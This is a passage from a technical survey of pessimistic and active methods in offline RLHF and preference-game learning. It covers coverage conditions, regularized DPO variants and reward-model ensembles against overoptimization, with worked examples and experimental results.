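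The proof doesn't need such a strong assumption. It compares P̂ only with the true function, so limiting the mean squared error of each pair of candidates across all prompts would be enough. This coefficient is also at most 100 in the example, though it would still be stricter than Ye and colleagues' coefficient, which lets errors on different prompts cancel.

The pessimistic proof needs coverage only against a penalised best response, whose probabilities are at most e^η times the reference policy's, whereas the error e is a maximum over every response the reference policy could give, however rarely. Averaging the error over π̂ and π\* would avoid this maximum, since both are softmax policies whose probabilities are also at most e^η times the reference policy's. If both responses in every comparison came from the reference policy, the coverage coefficient would then be at most e^(2η), as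 in the pessimistic theorem.

### What pessimism adds for a single learner

When a true reward exists and there is no opponent, researchers have worked out the role of pessimism in more detail. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, proved that the penalised loss from maximizing a fitted reward r̂ is at most

η · average of (r̂ − r)² under π_mid,

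where π_mid is the softmax policy for some blend of the true and fitted rewards. The error is again squared. But nobody knows the blend, so the data have to cover every policy that might result. Their algorithm satisfies this condition partly by collecting a second batch of labels from an intermediate policy, which a learner with a fixed dataset cannot do.

They also prove a lower bound for both ratings and comparisons. To reach a loss of ε, any method needs at least on the order of min(η/ε, 1/ε²) · log(class size) samples on some problem. The fast rate therefore disappears under any algorithm as the penalty weakens. For a single learner, the dependence on η is linear, so the fast rate applies once n exceeds roughly η² instead of η⁶.

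A learner needs no separate coverage assumption if the data come from the reference policy and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Any softmax policy then gives each response at most e^η times as often as the reference policy does, so the loss of the plain estimate is at most of order η · e^η/n. The factor e^η is about 2.7 at η = 1 but about 22,000 at η = 10.

Pessimism can replace this factor with coverage of the best policy alone. In *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) subtract a pointwise penalty from the fitted reward so that, with high probability, the resulting estimate never exceeds the true reward. As the reward moves from the true one towards this low estimate, the policy shifts probability away from the responses that the estimate underrates most. The average squared error under π_mid is therefore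 largest when π_mid is the best policy, so the data need to cover only that policy.

Overrating a response can do much more harm here than underrating it by the same amount. In the first example of overoptimization, with η = 1, overrating a rare response by 8 points led the learner to give it 75% of the time. Even if that response is as good as the others, the penalised loss is 4.6 points. If the learner had underrated it by 8 points, the loss would be only 0.001 points. Pessimism ensures that any large errors are underestimates.

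The resulting loss is of order η · C · log(|R|/δ)/n, where C measures pointwise coverage of the best policy. This method is pessimistic and still achieves the 1/n rate, so pessimism does not require the slower rate in Ye and colleagues' theorem. A lower bound shows that some coverage factor must multiply η/n, although the bound uses the largest ratio of probabilities instead of the pointwise coefficient.

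Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, obtain the 1/n rate from comparisons, again with pessimism and coverage of the best policy, even when annotators randomly flip some labels to protect their privacy. If they flip a quarter of the labels, the bound requires four times as many comparisons. For rewards between 0 and B, the bound also has a factor of e^B, which plays the same role as κ.

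*Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to the forward KL divergence, KL(π₀ ‖ π), which mainly penalises a policy for giving low probability to responses that the reference policy gives. The argument about π_mid fails here because the average error may rise or fall along the way even when the estimate is pessimistic. The paper's proof is different but still requires the estimate to be below the true reward, and its bound depends more heavily on coverage. The same pessimistic algorithm also has a 1/√n guarantee that doesn't depend on η and so still holds when the penalty is weak.

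Zhang and colleagues' theorem is closest to the 2024 result, which does not use pessimism. Unilateral coverage includes every response the learner might switch to, so when preferences come from a reward, it amounts to covering all policies. Pessimism helps less in games because learning an equilibrium generally requires unilateral coverage anyway. It could still help with clearly bad deviations, which the data can cover less well under the refined pessimistic bounds. Zhang and colleagues left non-zero-sum games for future work, and *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* studies them.

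Zhao and colleagues (2025) proved that a single learner needs neither pessimism nor coverage under penalties with stronger curvature than the KL penalty, such as the χ² divergence, which averages (π/π₀ − 1)² over the reference policy's responses. In their simulations, poorer coverage increased the loss under the KL penalty but made little difference under χ² once the dataset was large enough. They explain that the stronger penalty keeps both the learned policy and the best penalised policy close to the reference policy. This makes the best penalised policy easier to learn, but it may be little better than the reference policy.

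## What the data must cover, and how to collect what is missing

In cautious learning from comparisons, data that cover one good policy are enough when a true reward exists. In a preference game, a guarantee against every opponent requires comparisons between the equilibrium policy and any response an opponent might give, and datasets for language models probably fall far short. If more labels can be collected, the learner can use lower and upper value estimates to find the missing comparisons.

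### Why covering the equilibrium is not enough

Suppose there are two responses, 1 and 2, and annotators have only compared each response with a copy of itself. Every label is then a coin flip, whatever annotators think of the two responses. If one response always beats the other, the Nash policy always gives the winning response. The data cover that policy playing against itself whether 1 or 2 wins, but they fit both possibilities equally well, so they can't be used to identify the Nash policy.

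Take any policy, let p be the probability that it gives response 1, and switch off the KL penalty.

- If 1 always beats 2, the worst opponent always gives 1. The policy wins p/2 of its matches, so its shortfall is (1 − p)/2.
- If 2 always beats 1, the worst opponent always gives 2. The policy wins (1 − p)/2 of its matches, so its shortfall is p/2.

The two shortfalls add up to 0.5, so at least one of them is 0.25 or more. However much data of the same kind the learner has, the best it can do is give each response half the time, which has a shortfall of exactly 0.25 in both games.

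Zhang, Wang and colleagues use the same two payoff tables to prove their result for comparisons. Their annotators compare whole outcomes, such as both players choosing 1 and both choosing 2. These two outcomes have equal payoffs in either game, so the labels are again coin flips. Their figure for the Nash gap is 0.5 instead of 0.25 because the gap adds up both players' shortfalls. The formal statement, like their upper bound, is flawed because it measures uncertainty about absolute rewards, but the conclusion still holds.

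A single missing deviation can cause failure, as Cui and Du (2022) show in *When are Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games Solvable?* Their example is a game with observed payoffs, in which the row player wants the payoff to be high and the column player wants it to be low.

| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| a₂ | 0 or 1 | 0.75 |

The dataset contains every pair of actions except (a₂, b₁). If the missing payoff is 0, the equilibrium is (a₁, b₁), and if it is 1, the equilibrium is (a₂, b₂). Either way, the data cover the equilibrium and all but one of the deviations from it. For any strategies the players choose, the Nash gaps in the two games add up to at least 0.5, so the gap is at least 0.25 in at least one of them.

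A preference game needs three responses to fail like this, because comparing response 1 with response 2 fills in two cells of the table. Suppose annotators prefer A to B 80% of the time and C to B 75% of the time, and have never compared A with C. The Nash policy always gives A if A always beats C, and always gives C if C always beats A. The only uncovered deviation is the switch between A and C, and the same argument as before gives a shortfall of at least 0.25 in one of the two games.

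In this example, assuming a reward lets the learner rank A above C without any comparisons between them. Under a Bradley–Terry model, A's odds of 4 to 1 against B and C's odds of 3 to 1 against B imply that A beats C with odds of 4 to 3, or 57% of the time. A general preference function allows any preference between A and C, so the learner needs data comparing the two. If real preferences contain cycles, the reward model's inference may be wrong, and this dataset would not reveal the error.

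Cui and Du call unilateral coverage necessary in the sense that no weaker condition works for every game, but a particular game may need much less. Rough estimates can rule out clearly bad deviations, as the refined bounds for the two-sided gap showed. Cui and Du also treat the payoffs of different action pairs as unrelated, whereas a preference model that generalizes well could predict the missing payoff from others.

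### What each guarantee requires

The table compares the main guarantees. The last column gives the rate at which the error shrinks with n, leaving out all other factors.

| Rule | The data must cover | The guarantee | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst plausible reward (Zhan and colleagues) | One good policy, relative to the baseline | Nearly as good as that policy | 1/√n |
| Pessimistic Nash policy (Ye and colleagues) | The Nash policy against every opponent, with errors averaged over prompts | Almost no opponent advantage, after KL penalties | 1/√n |
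| Restricted opponent (Gupta and colleagues) | No particular policy; the learner sets C, which decides which opponents count | Almost no advantage for covered opponents | 1/√n |
| No pessimism (Zhang and colleagues) | The Nash policy against every opponent, with the worst error at each prompt and pair | Almost no opponent advantage, after KL penalties | 1/n |
| Two-sided gap (Zhang, Wang and colleagues) | The equilibrium and every deviation by one player | No player gains much by deviating | 1/√n |

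Two of these rules don't require unilateral coverage, one because it assumes that a reward exists and the other because it ignores opponents outside the data. Cui and Du's result doesn't affect either rule, but it applies to anyone who wants a guarantee against all opponents, including Zhang and colleagues, who cite it as the reason for their assumption.

### How far language-model data fall short

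Ye and colleagues (2024) doubt that good coverage is realistic for language models, and they give two figures as evidence. The first comes from a 2022 paper by Bai and colleagues on training a helpful and harmless assistant. The average ratio of a response's probability under the current policy to its probability under the initial policy exceeded e²⁵, or about 72 billion, during training. For the second, Ye and colleagues considered using Google's Gemma-7B-it to generate responses for training the smaller Gemma-2B-it. They measured an average KL divergence of 456.4 between the two models on 15,000 prompts.

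The second figure, a KL divergence of 456.4, is an average of log probability ratios. Because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, the average ratio is at least e⁴⁵⁶, or about 10¹⁹⁸. The divergence is this large because it adds up over the tokens of a response, so longer responses increase it even when the models differ no more at each token. If responses were 400 tokens long, a divergence of about 1.1 per token would be enough to reach this total.

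Neither figure is the coverage coefficient, which can be modest even when the probability ratio is extremely large, if preference models generalize well to unfamiliar answers. The Gemma figure also compares two existing models, neither of which is a Nash policy. Ye and colleagues don't state the direction of the divergence. Coverage depends on how unlikely the learner's responses are under the data policy, and the divergence in the other direction can be quite different.

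The first figure is more relevant because it describes how far training moved a policy from its starting point. A penalised best response in a preference game has ratios of at most e^η, so ratios above e²⁵ would need η above 25. The general limit on coverage from the earlier analysis, e^(2η), would then exceed e⁵⁰. The strong assumptions therefore look unrealistic when the penalty is weak, but a strong penalty would rule out such ratios.

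Distance from the reference policy is an unreliable sign that a policy is bad. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* found high-quality policies at a large KL divergence, and it calls the usual KL penalty too pessimistic because it excludes them. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) proves that DPO, IPO and a related method can fail in the opposite way. When the data cover some choices poorly, these methods can favour a bad response that looks good by chance, even if they stay close to the initial model. For example, if the reference policy gives a bad response one time in ten, a policy that always gives it has a KL divergence of only log 10, or about 2.3, and the only evidence for the change may be a single lucky comparison.

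A more direct way to measure C would be to train several preference models on the same comparisons, then compare their disagreement on the data with their disagreement on the new policy's responses. The ratio of the squared disagreements would estimate C from below, since a few models cannot represent the whole class. In *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024) found coverage coefficients hard to measure even in much smaller problems, because the definitions range over entire classes of functions. They reported the accuracy of the fitted models instead.

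### Choosing the next comparison

A learner that can request labels should request them for comparisons that could change its choice of policy. If the second of two policies is used as the baseline for the first, the gap between the first policy's upper and lower values shows how much the plausible reward models differ on which policy is better, and by how much.

In the earlier example, annotators had compared A with B a hundred times and C with A twice. With a slack of 2, the distance is 0.88 for A and B, 10.54 for A and C, and 11.02 for B and C. A learner that chose the pair with the largest distance would collect a label for B and C. That would waste a label, because A is better than B under every model in the version space, so B cannot be the best response. A learner restricted to responses that are best under at least one plausible model would collect a label for A and C instead. One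 more win for C would then be enough for the pessimistic rule to switch from A to C.

Pace and colleagues use this idea for learners that have a fixed set of recorded trajectories without rewards. The learner cannot act in the real environment, for instance because it would be treating patients, but it can ask an expert to compare trajectories. Their algorithm, Sim-OPRL, invents the trajectories it asks about:

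1. Fit a model of the transitions to the recorded trajectories, and make it pessimistic about states and actions that the data cover poorly.
2. For each reward function in the version space, find the best policy in that pessimistic model. These policies are the candidates.
3. Choose the two candidates whose trajectories cause the most disagreement, on average, about which one the expert would prefer.
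4. Simulate one trajectory from each, ask for a label and update the version space.

After the last label, the learner chooses the policy with the highest value under the worst combination of reward and transition models. The method is optimistic about rewards while it collects labels, because an expert can correct an overestimate. It stays pessimistic about transitions throughout, because the expert's labels can't correct errors in the transition model.

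Pace and colleagues compare this with asking about recorded trajectories, either at random or by choosing the pair with the most disagreement. For recorded trajectories, the part of the loss due to errors in the reward is at most

2κ · √(c · C · log(N_R/δ)/n),

where N_R is the bracketing number of the reward class and c is a constant. Choosing the most uncertain pairs multiplies this by a factor that is at most 1 but may equal 1. For Sim-OPRL, they state the same bound without C. Both methods have a further loss from errors in the transition model, which depends on how well the recorded trajectories cover the best policy. If that loss uses up half of the error the learner can tolerate, the number of labels it needs rises fourfold.

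The bound for Sim-OPRL can't hold for every reward class. Suppose one of a million responses is worth 1, all others are worth 0, and the class contains one reward function for each possibility. The bound depends on the logarithm of the class size, which is only about 14 here, so it grows very slowly with the number of responses. But any comparison that leaves out the good response gives a random label and rules out at most two candidates. However the comparisons are chosen, finding the good response therefore takes on the order of hundreds of thousands of labels, and that number grows in proportion to the number of responses. A correct bound has to include some measure of how much each comparison reveals about the others.

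The experiments still favour choosing comparisons by policy. The table gives the number of labels, averaged over six runs, that each method needed to come within 20 points of the best possible return on a scale from 0 to 100. The last method has an advantage because it can act in the real environment.

| Task | Most uncertain recorded pair | Sim-OPRL | Real environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star (small artificial problem) | 30 | 4 | 4 |
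| Gridworld | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| Four rooms (navigation) | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| HalfCheetah (simulated robot) | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Sepsis treatment (simulated patients) | 642 | 225 | 75 |

Sim-OPRL needed 23% to 30% fewer labels in three tasks and 65% fewer in the sepsis task. The largest reduction was in the Star problem, which Pace and colleagues also use to illustrate why pessimism about transitions matters. Performance on that problem fell when they removed this pessimism from either the simulated trajectories or the final policy. Recorded trajectories from nearly optimal policies reduced the number of labels needed, but those from optimal policies made the reward harder to learn because they were too similar.

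### Comparing recorded trajectories

Simulation requires a good transition model. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, choose their comparisons from recorded trajectories instead, but still look for information about the best policy. In their theoretical version, the learner picks the candidates π₁ and π₂ for which

(V₁(π₁) − V₂(π₁)) − (V₁(π₂) − V₂(π₂))

is largest, where V₁ and V₂ are the values under any two plausible reward functions. Rearranged, this is the advantage of π₁ over π₂ under one reward function minus the same advantage under the other. Its maximum over reward functions is exactly the distance between the upper and lower values of π₁ with π₂ as the baseline.

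The loss of the resulting policy is at most of order

√(C · log(N · |Q| · |Π|)/(N · (1 − γ)²)) + √(κ · d · log(n · |R|)/(n · (1 − γ))).

Here N is the size of the recorded dataset, γ is the discount factor, and |Q|, |Π| and |R| are the sizes of the classes of value functions, policies and differences in return. The eluder dimension d is roughly the length of the longest sequence of comparisons in which every answer could still surprise a learner that knows the earlier ones. For linear rewards, d grows about as fast as the number of features. In the example with a million responses, d is at least half a million, so this bound correctly reflects how hard the search is.

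In practice, Yang and colleagues train several reward models and a value function for each. They then choose the pair of recorded trajectories that maximizes the same expression, with these value functions in place of V₁ and V₂. This rule drops the set of candidate policies, so the theorem doesn't directly apply. When training the final policy, they lower the discount factor where the value functions disagree most. This is a simple form of pessimism, because the policy relies less on distant rewards that may be overestimated.

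With ten labels per task, OPRIDE averaged 67 on ten robot-arm tasks (the paper's table prints 65.3, but its rows average 67.3). A method that looks for disagreement between reward models averaged 30, and an earlier method that also seeks information about the best policy averaged 57. OPRIDE's gain over the earlier method was smaller on six tasks in which a simulated robot navigates a maze, with averages of 57 and 53.

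An ablation on seven arm tasks varied only how comparisons were chosen, keeping the lowered discount factor throughout. Random comparisons gave an average score of 58, pairs with the most disagreement about rewards gave 57, and OPRIDE's choice gave 83. Most of the improvement over random comparisons came from inserting a peg, where the score rose from 14 to 79, and sweeping, where it rose from 29 to 79.

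Some of these scores depend little on the labels. On one pushing task, training with a reward of zero everywhere scored 57.5, while OPRIDE scored 59.1. On a soccer task, rewarding the opposite of the true goal scored 44.0, while OPRIDE scored 45.4. Offline algorithms tend to stay close to the recorded behaviour, which can be good enough without useful rewards. The sweeping task is better evidence of the labels' effect, since training with a reward of zero scored only 29 there.

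Expert demonstrations can also narrow the set of candidates before the first comparison. Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025), in *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, first imitate N recorded demonstrations. They keep only policies whose trajectories have a similar distribution to those of the imitation, with an allowed distance that shrinks like 1/√N, and then ask for comparisons between the remaining policies they are most uncertain about. Over n comparisons, the total loss of the policies they try is at most of order

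√n · (√log(1 + n/N) + 1/√(N · γ_min)),

where γ_min is the smallest nonzero probability with which the expert visits any part of the problem. For fixed n, the loss goes to zero as N grows. But the analysis assumes that the demonstrations come from the best policy, so with enough of them the learner could simply copy the expert and would hardly need the comparisons.

### An opponent that looks for uncertainty

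In a preference game, a learner that can collect labels doesn't have to assume unilateral coverage, because it can create it. The online algorithm of Ye and colleagues does this with two players that have different jobs. In each round, the main agent fits P̂ to all comparisons so far and plays the Nash policy π̂ of the fitted game, with neither pessimism nor optimism. The second player, which they call the enhancer, chooses the opponent π′ for which this ratio is largest:

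the largest value, over all P in the class, of |average of P − P̂ under π̂ and π′| / √(λ + sum over past rounds of the mean of (P − P̂)² on that round's data).

The ratio is large if some preference function agrees with P̂ on past comparisons but disagrees with it about the match between π̂ and π′. Annotators then compare m pairs of responses, where each pair has one response from each player.

In the example where nobody has compared A with C, suppose the main agent gives A. The data already show how A does against B, so the enhancer gives C. Annotators then compare A with C, the missing comparison that had made the equilibrium impossible to find.

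Since π̂ is the Nash policy of the fitted game, it scores at least 1/2 against every opponent under P̂. Its true score against any opponent can therefore fall below 1/2 by at most the largest error P̂ makes in π̂'s matches. The enhancer always plays the opponent with the largest ratio, so if that ratio is small, the data cover π̂ against every opponent. This argument doesn't involve the true Nash policy, so the data don't need to cover it.

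It remains to show that the ratio becomes small. Every round with a large ratio adds comparisons on which plausible functions disagree, and this can happen only so often. The eluder coefficient d, a close relative of the eluder dimension, limits the sum of the squared ratios over all rounds, with each capped at 1. After T ≥ 2d rounds, at least one round must have a squared ratio of at most 1/2. If each round collects

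m = 18 · T · log(2T · |P|/δ)/ε²

comparisons, then with probability at least 1 − δ the main agent's shortfall in some round is at most ε. The learner uses a validation set to choose among the policies from different rounds.

Suppose T is 20, with a thousand candidate functions, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1. The online theorem then requires about 490,000 comparisons per round, or 9.8 million in total. The offline theorem requires 32,000 · C, so the online theorem requires fewer once C exceeds about 300. If coverage for language models is even roughly as poor as the probability ratios suggest, it requires far fewer. But that also depends on d, which is large for preference models that generalize little from one comparison to another.

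Finding the most uncertain opponent is impractical with neural networks, so in Ye and colleagues' experiments the enhancer instead samples four responses from the main agent and returns the winner of a small tournament between them. This keeps the enhancer close to the main agent, with a KL divergence of at most about 0.64 if the winner is the response with the highest reward. The enhancer therefore selects for good responses instead of uncertain ones.

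The online method beat offline IPO 78% of the time when judged by the same preference model that had supplied the labels. In a separate test, GPT-4 compared each model's answers with its own on AlpacaEval 2, a standard set of instructions. The starting model won 4.6% of the time, offline DPO 9.3%, offline IPO 9.4%, and the online method 17.7%. The online method's lead under a second judge makes it less likely that its improvement came from exploiting one judge's errors.

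These results don't show that seeking uncertainty helps, since no version of the enhancer sought it. The online method probably also used more labels, because a tournament between four responses takes three comparisons per prompt, while the offline methods used one.

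## Turning the worst case into a trainable objective

Nearly every guarantee for pessimism assumes that the learner can find the worst reward model in the version space. A formula gives this model when rewards are linear. With neural networks, the learner would have to search billions of parameters for the model that scores the policy lowest while still fitting the data, and repeat the search whenever the policy changed. Nobody does this exactly, so practical methods replace the version space with a penalty for fitting the data badly, or with a handful of trained models. Several of these methods beat standard training in experiments, but each gives up part of the guarantee, and few of the experiments use an ordinary KL penalty that was tuned with equal care.

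### From a set to a price

Write V_r(π) for the average reward of π minus that of the baseline policy when r is the reward model, and let misfit(r) = log L(r̂) − log L(r). The likelihood version space contains the models with misfit at most ζ, so the lower value of π is

min over r of V_r(π), subject to misfit(r) ≤ ζ.

Lagrangian relaxation removes the constraint by charging a price λ for every unit of misfit:

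min over r of [V_r(π) + λ · misfit(r)].

For any model r in the version space and any λ ≥ 0, λ · (misfit(r) − ζ) is zero or negative. So if the search finds the true minimum, the penalised minimum minus λζ is never above the lower value, whatever the class of models. If the class is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members, the two are equal for some λ. P3O and PRPO rely on the same relaxation.

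The penalty weight that makes them equal differs from policy to policy. In the earlier example, annotators preferred A to B in 70 of 100 comparisons and preferred C to A in both of two. With A as the baseline and ζ = 2, a weight of about 0.79 reproduces C's lower value of −0.54, but B's lower value of −1.30 requires a weight of about 0.12. A learner that uses one weight for every policy in effect uses a different slack for each. For this reason, Cen, Mei and colleagues (2025) write the slack as a function of the policy in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*.

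The difference can change the learner's choice. Under the exact max-min rule, the learner always gives A. With a fixed weight of at most 1 and no KL penalty, it gives C with probability λ, and the worst reward model rates C as high as A. Cen and colleagues' theory sets λ = 1/√n, which is about 0.1 here, so the learner gives C a tenth of the time based on two wins.

The statistical guarantee survives almost intact. Suppose a model's reward differences have a root-mean-square error of E on the compared pairs. It can underrate the target policy T by at most √C · E, where C is Zhan and colleagues' coverage coefficient. By the earlier inequality between likelihood and prediction error, its misfit exceeds the true model's by at least n · E²/κ² − 2 · log(|R|/δ). The loss against T is therefore at most

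max over E of [√C · E − λ · n · E²/κ²] + 2λ · log(|R|/δ) = κ² · C/(4λn) + 2λ · log(|R|/δ).

The best λ gives a bound of κ · √(2 · C · log(|R|/δ)/n), which has the same form as the bound for the exact rule. But the best λ depends on C, which is unknown. Setting λ in proportion to 1/√n without adjusting for C makes the bound grow in proportion to C instead of √C, so offsetting a hundredfold increase in C takes 10,000 times as many comparisons instead of 100 times.

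### How a supervised loss appears

The penalised problem still has a minimum inside a maximum. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, turn it into a single loss for the policy. With the KL penalty included, the derivation runs as follows:

1. Swap the order, so that the learner first minimizes over reward models and the policy then responds to the chosen model.
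2. For a fixed r, the best policy π_r is the familiar one, proportional to π₀(a|x) · exp(η · r(x, a)). Its penalised value at prompt x is (1/η) · log Z(x), where Z(x) is the average of exp(η · r(x, a)) under the reference policy.
3. Rearranging the formula for π_r gives r(x, a) = (1/η) · log(π_r(a|x)/π₀(a|x)) + (1/η) · log Z(x). Subtracting the reward of a baseline response b from the value in step 2 cancels Z(x) and leaves −(1/η) · log(π_r(b|x)/π₀(b|x)).
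4. The likelihood depends only on reward differences, in which Z(x) also cancels. Written in terms of the policy, it is the DPO loss.

Dividing by λn and dropping a constant, the learner minimizes

average DPO loss + (1/(ηλn)) · average of −log π(b|x) over baseline responses.

The second term is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss, which trains a model to imitate given answers. If the baseline is the distribution of preferred responses, the learner runs DPO while also imitating those responses. Liu and colleagues call this regularized preference optimization.

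Imitation counts as pessimism here because the adversary chooses a reward model under which even the best policy gains little over the baseline, and the best policy under such a model often gives the baseline's responses.

In the paper's example of what the extra term prevents, there are three responses, a, b and c, and the only label ranks a above b. DPO's loss is at its minimum whenever b has probability zero and a has positive probability, so a policy that gives a half the time and the unseen response c the other half is optimal. With the supervised term, the only optimum is to always give a.

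The guarantee can fail at the swap in step 1. In the earlier example, response D gains 3 points and E loses 1 under one reward model, and the reverse holds under the other, so the max-min rule mixes the two responses equally. After the swap, the learner commits to one of the two models. Without a KL penalty, its best policy is then to always give D or always give E, which may turn out 1 point worse than the baseline. If the class also contains the average of the two models, the swapped problem selects that average, under which both responses gain 1 point. The KL penalty then makes the learner split its probability equally between them if the reference policy gives them equally often.

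Liu and colleagues therefore assume a condition slightly weaker than convexity. Linear reward classes satisfy it. Networks of a fixed size generally do not form a convex class, because the average of two networks may require a bigger network. The policy network must also be able to represent the best policy for every reward model. Under these conditions, the loss against any well-covered policy shrinks like 1/√n, with the dependence on C derived above. Liu and colleagues measure raw reward instead of penalised reward, so their bound has an extra term, KL(T ‖ π₀)/√n.

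Their theorem also prescribes a weight for the value term proportional to 1/(1 + e^R)², where R is the largest reward. For R = 10, that factor is about 2 in a billion. In the experiments, they instead used held-out data to choose a weight of 0.005.

In those experiments, Liu and colleagues trained two language models of about 7 billion parameters by adding the supervised term to published DPO recipes. GPT-4 preferred the result to plain DPO in 56% of 150 comparisons for the first model and 54% for the second. The standard error is about 4 points, so neither figure is clearly different from chance. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-controlled win rate rose from 21.2% to 23.3% for the first model and from 15.4% to 15.5% for the second. They also report that the preferred responses kept a higher probability during training, but the supervised term raises that probability directly, so this isn't independent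 evidence of better answers.

Liu and colleagues kept DPO's KL weight at its original value, so these results do not compare their method with a well-tuned KL penalty. They argue that changing the weight could not replace the supervised term, because retuning only rescales each example's gradient, while the supervised term changes the gradient's direction. This is true for a single pair, but over a whole dataset, rescaling some pairs more than others changes the direction of the total gradient. Their argument therefore does not show how well a retuned DPO run would perform.

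### One sign between pessimism and optimism

Cen and colleagues arrive at nearly the same loss from the other end. They start with maximum likelihood and add a multiple of J\*(r), the penalised value of the best policy under r. Adding J\*(r) to the loss favours models that promise little, which is pessimism. Subtracting it favours models that promise a lot, which is optimism, and they use that version when the learner can collect new labels. To remove the unknown constant in the rewards, they fix the average reward of a "calibration" distribution at zero, so this distribution plays the part of the baseline. The same substitution as before gives

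total DPO loss + s · (1/(ηλ)) · average of log π(b|x) over calibration responses,

with s = −1 for fixed data and s = +1 for learning with new labels. With fixed data, training pulls the policy towards the calibration responses, and with new labels it pushes the policy away from them.

Only the pessimistic case needs a convex class, because it requires swapping the maximum over policies with the minimum over reward models. The optimistic case maximizes over both, so the order doesn't matter.

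If the calibration distribution is the reference policy π₀, the pessimistic term equals KL(π₀ ‖ π) up to a constant, so it acts as a second KL penalty, in the forward direction. This makes a comparison with a single, carefully tuned penalty even more important.

Cen and colleagues prove that the loss shrinks like 1/√n for linear rewards, but their proof loses the main advantage of pessimism, which is that the data need to cover only the best policy. Their bound also depends on the squared uncertainty about the learned policy relative to the calibration distribution. If the learned policy relies on a feature that never varies in the data, that quantity can grow in proportion to n, making the bound useless. This is probably a weakness of the proof, since Liu and colleagues need coverage of the target alone for a very similar objective.

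This is the fairest experimental comparison with standard methods, because Cen and colleagues tuned every method's settings on a validation set. They turned 1,119 multiple-choice science questions into 3,357 comparisons, each between the right answer and a wrong one, and trained three models on them. DPO's accuracy fell as training went on, while the pessimistic method's held steady. The pessimistic method also did much better than IPO. But picking the one correct answer from a few options is a narrow test, and most of the advantage over DPO appears when training runs too long.

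The optimistic version had a smaller edge. On summarization with new labels from another language model, it won about 45% of comparisons against an online version of DPO, lost about 41%, and tied the rest.

### Copying a reward model instead of the labels

In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) trace DPO's failures to its use of raw labels. Suppose that no response appears in more than one pair and that the policy can set each response's probability separately. Then a policy minimizes the DPO loss if it gives every losing response zero probability and every winning response any positive probability. Such a policy can put almost all of its probability on responses that are not in the data, and almost none on the winners. The KL weight affects how fast training approaches such a policy but doesn't rule it out. Real training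 is close to this case, since datasets usually contain one label per pair and the policy has billions of parameters.

Their remedy brings back a separate reward model. In DPO, a policy's implicit reward for a response is (1/η) · log(π(a|x)/π₀(a|x)). Fisch and colleagues train the policy so that differences in implicit reward match those of the reward model, using the squared error

[(1/η) · log(π(a|x)/π₀(a|x)) − (1/η) · log(π(b|x)/π₀(b|x)) − (r̂(x, a) − r̂(x, b))]².

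If r̂(a) − r̂(b) = 2 and η = 1, the trained policy's odds of a against b are e², or about 7.4, times the reference policy's. DPO, given one label in favour of a, would push those odds up without limit. The learner can compute all the rewards once before training and needs no new labels for the pairs it trains on.

A single reward model can still be wrong, so the pessimistic version uses a family of reward models and maximizes the policy's worst-case improvement over the reference policy across that family. Fisch and colleagues show that this is equivalent to adding another KL term to the squared error. The term is similar to the one Cen and colleagues get when they use the reference policy as the baseline.

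Part of the max-min argument carries over. If some member of the family has accurate reward differences, the policy's true improvement is at least its worst-case improvement, up to that member's error. But the construction does not ensure that the family contains such a member, whereas the likelihood version space contains the true model with a known probability.

In the experiments, distillation did about as well as DPO and IPO on preference data without a systematic bias. On deliberately biased data it did significantly better, especially in its pessimistic form. The added complexity of pessimistic distillation therefore seems worthwhile mainly when the data are misleading.

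### Ensembles as small version spaces

A family of reward models is usually an ensemble, a few networks trained on the same task with different random seeds or different data. An ensemble is a version space with very few members, so the learner can compute the minimum by scoring each response with every network.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward model ensembles help mitigate overoptimization*, proposed three ways to combine the scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The minimum is a pointwise rule, since a different network can give the lowest score for each response. According to Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, the minimum and the variance-penalized mean reduced overoptimization. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) reached similar conclusions for best-of-N sampling and reinforcement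 learning, but found that ensemble members can share errors and that ensembles, in the words of their title, "mitigate but do not eliminate" the problem.

Taking the minimum is less effective when the networks share errors. Suppose each of five networks is equally likely to overrate or underrate a given response. If their errors are independent, all five overrate it only about 3% of the time. If their errors are identical, this happens 50% of the time, and taking the minimum is no better than using one network. Even 3% is a lot when the policy can search through thousands of responses for those that every network overrates.

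Networks trained to fit the same data as well as possible are likely to share errors. In the example where C beat A twice, every well-trained member rates C above A. The ensemble lacks the models that made C's lower value negative, because training did not search for them. The minimum over the ensemble is therefore not a lower bound on the true value, and the last step of the max-min proof no longer holds.

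### Between the mean and the minimum

Hahami and colleagues derive one formula that contains all three of Coste and colleagues' rules. Treat the reward of a response as uncertain, with probability p(i) of being r(i). In an ensemble of K networks, each score has probability 1/K. An adversary may replace p with another distribution q, but it pays b times the KL divergence between them. The effective reward is

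min over q of [average of r under q + b · KL(q ‖ p)].

Let q\* be the distribution proportional to p(i) · exp(−r(i)/b). Substituting it into the expression shows that, for any q, the bracket equals

−b · log(average of exp(−r/b) under p) + b · KL(q ‖ q\*).

The last term is never negative and is zero at q = q\*, so the effective reward is −b · log E[exp(−r/b)], where E is the average under p.

Hahami and colleagues set b equal to the weight of the policy's own KL penalty, 1/η. If three networks score a response 1, 2 and 3, then at b = 1 the adversary gives these scores probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the effective reward is 1.69. The table also shows an approximation, the mean minus the sample variance divided by 2b.

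| b | Effective reward | Approximation |
|---|---|---|
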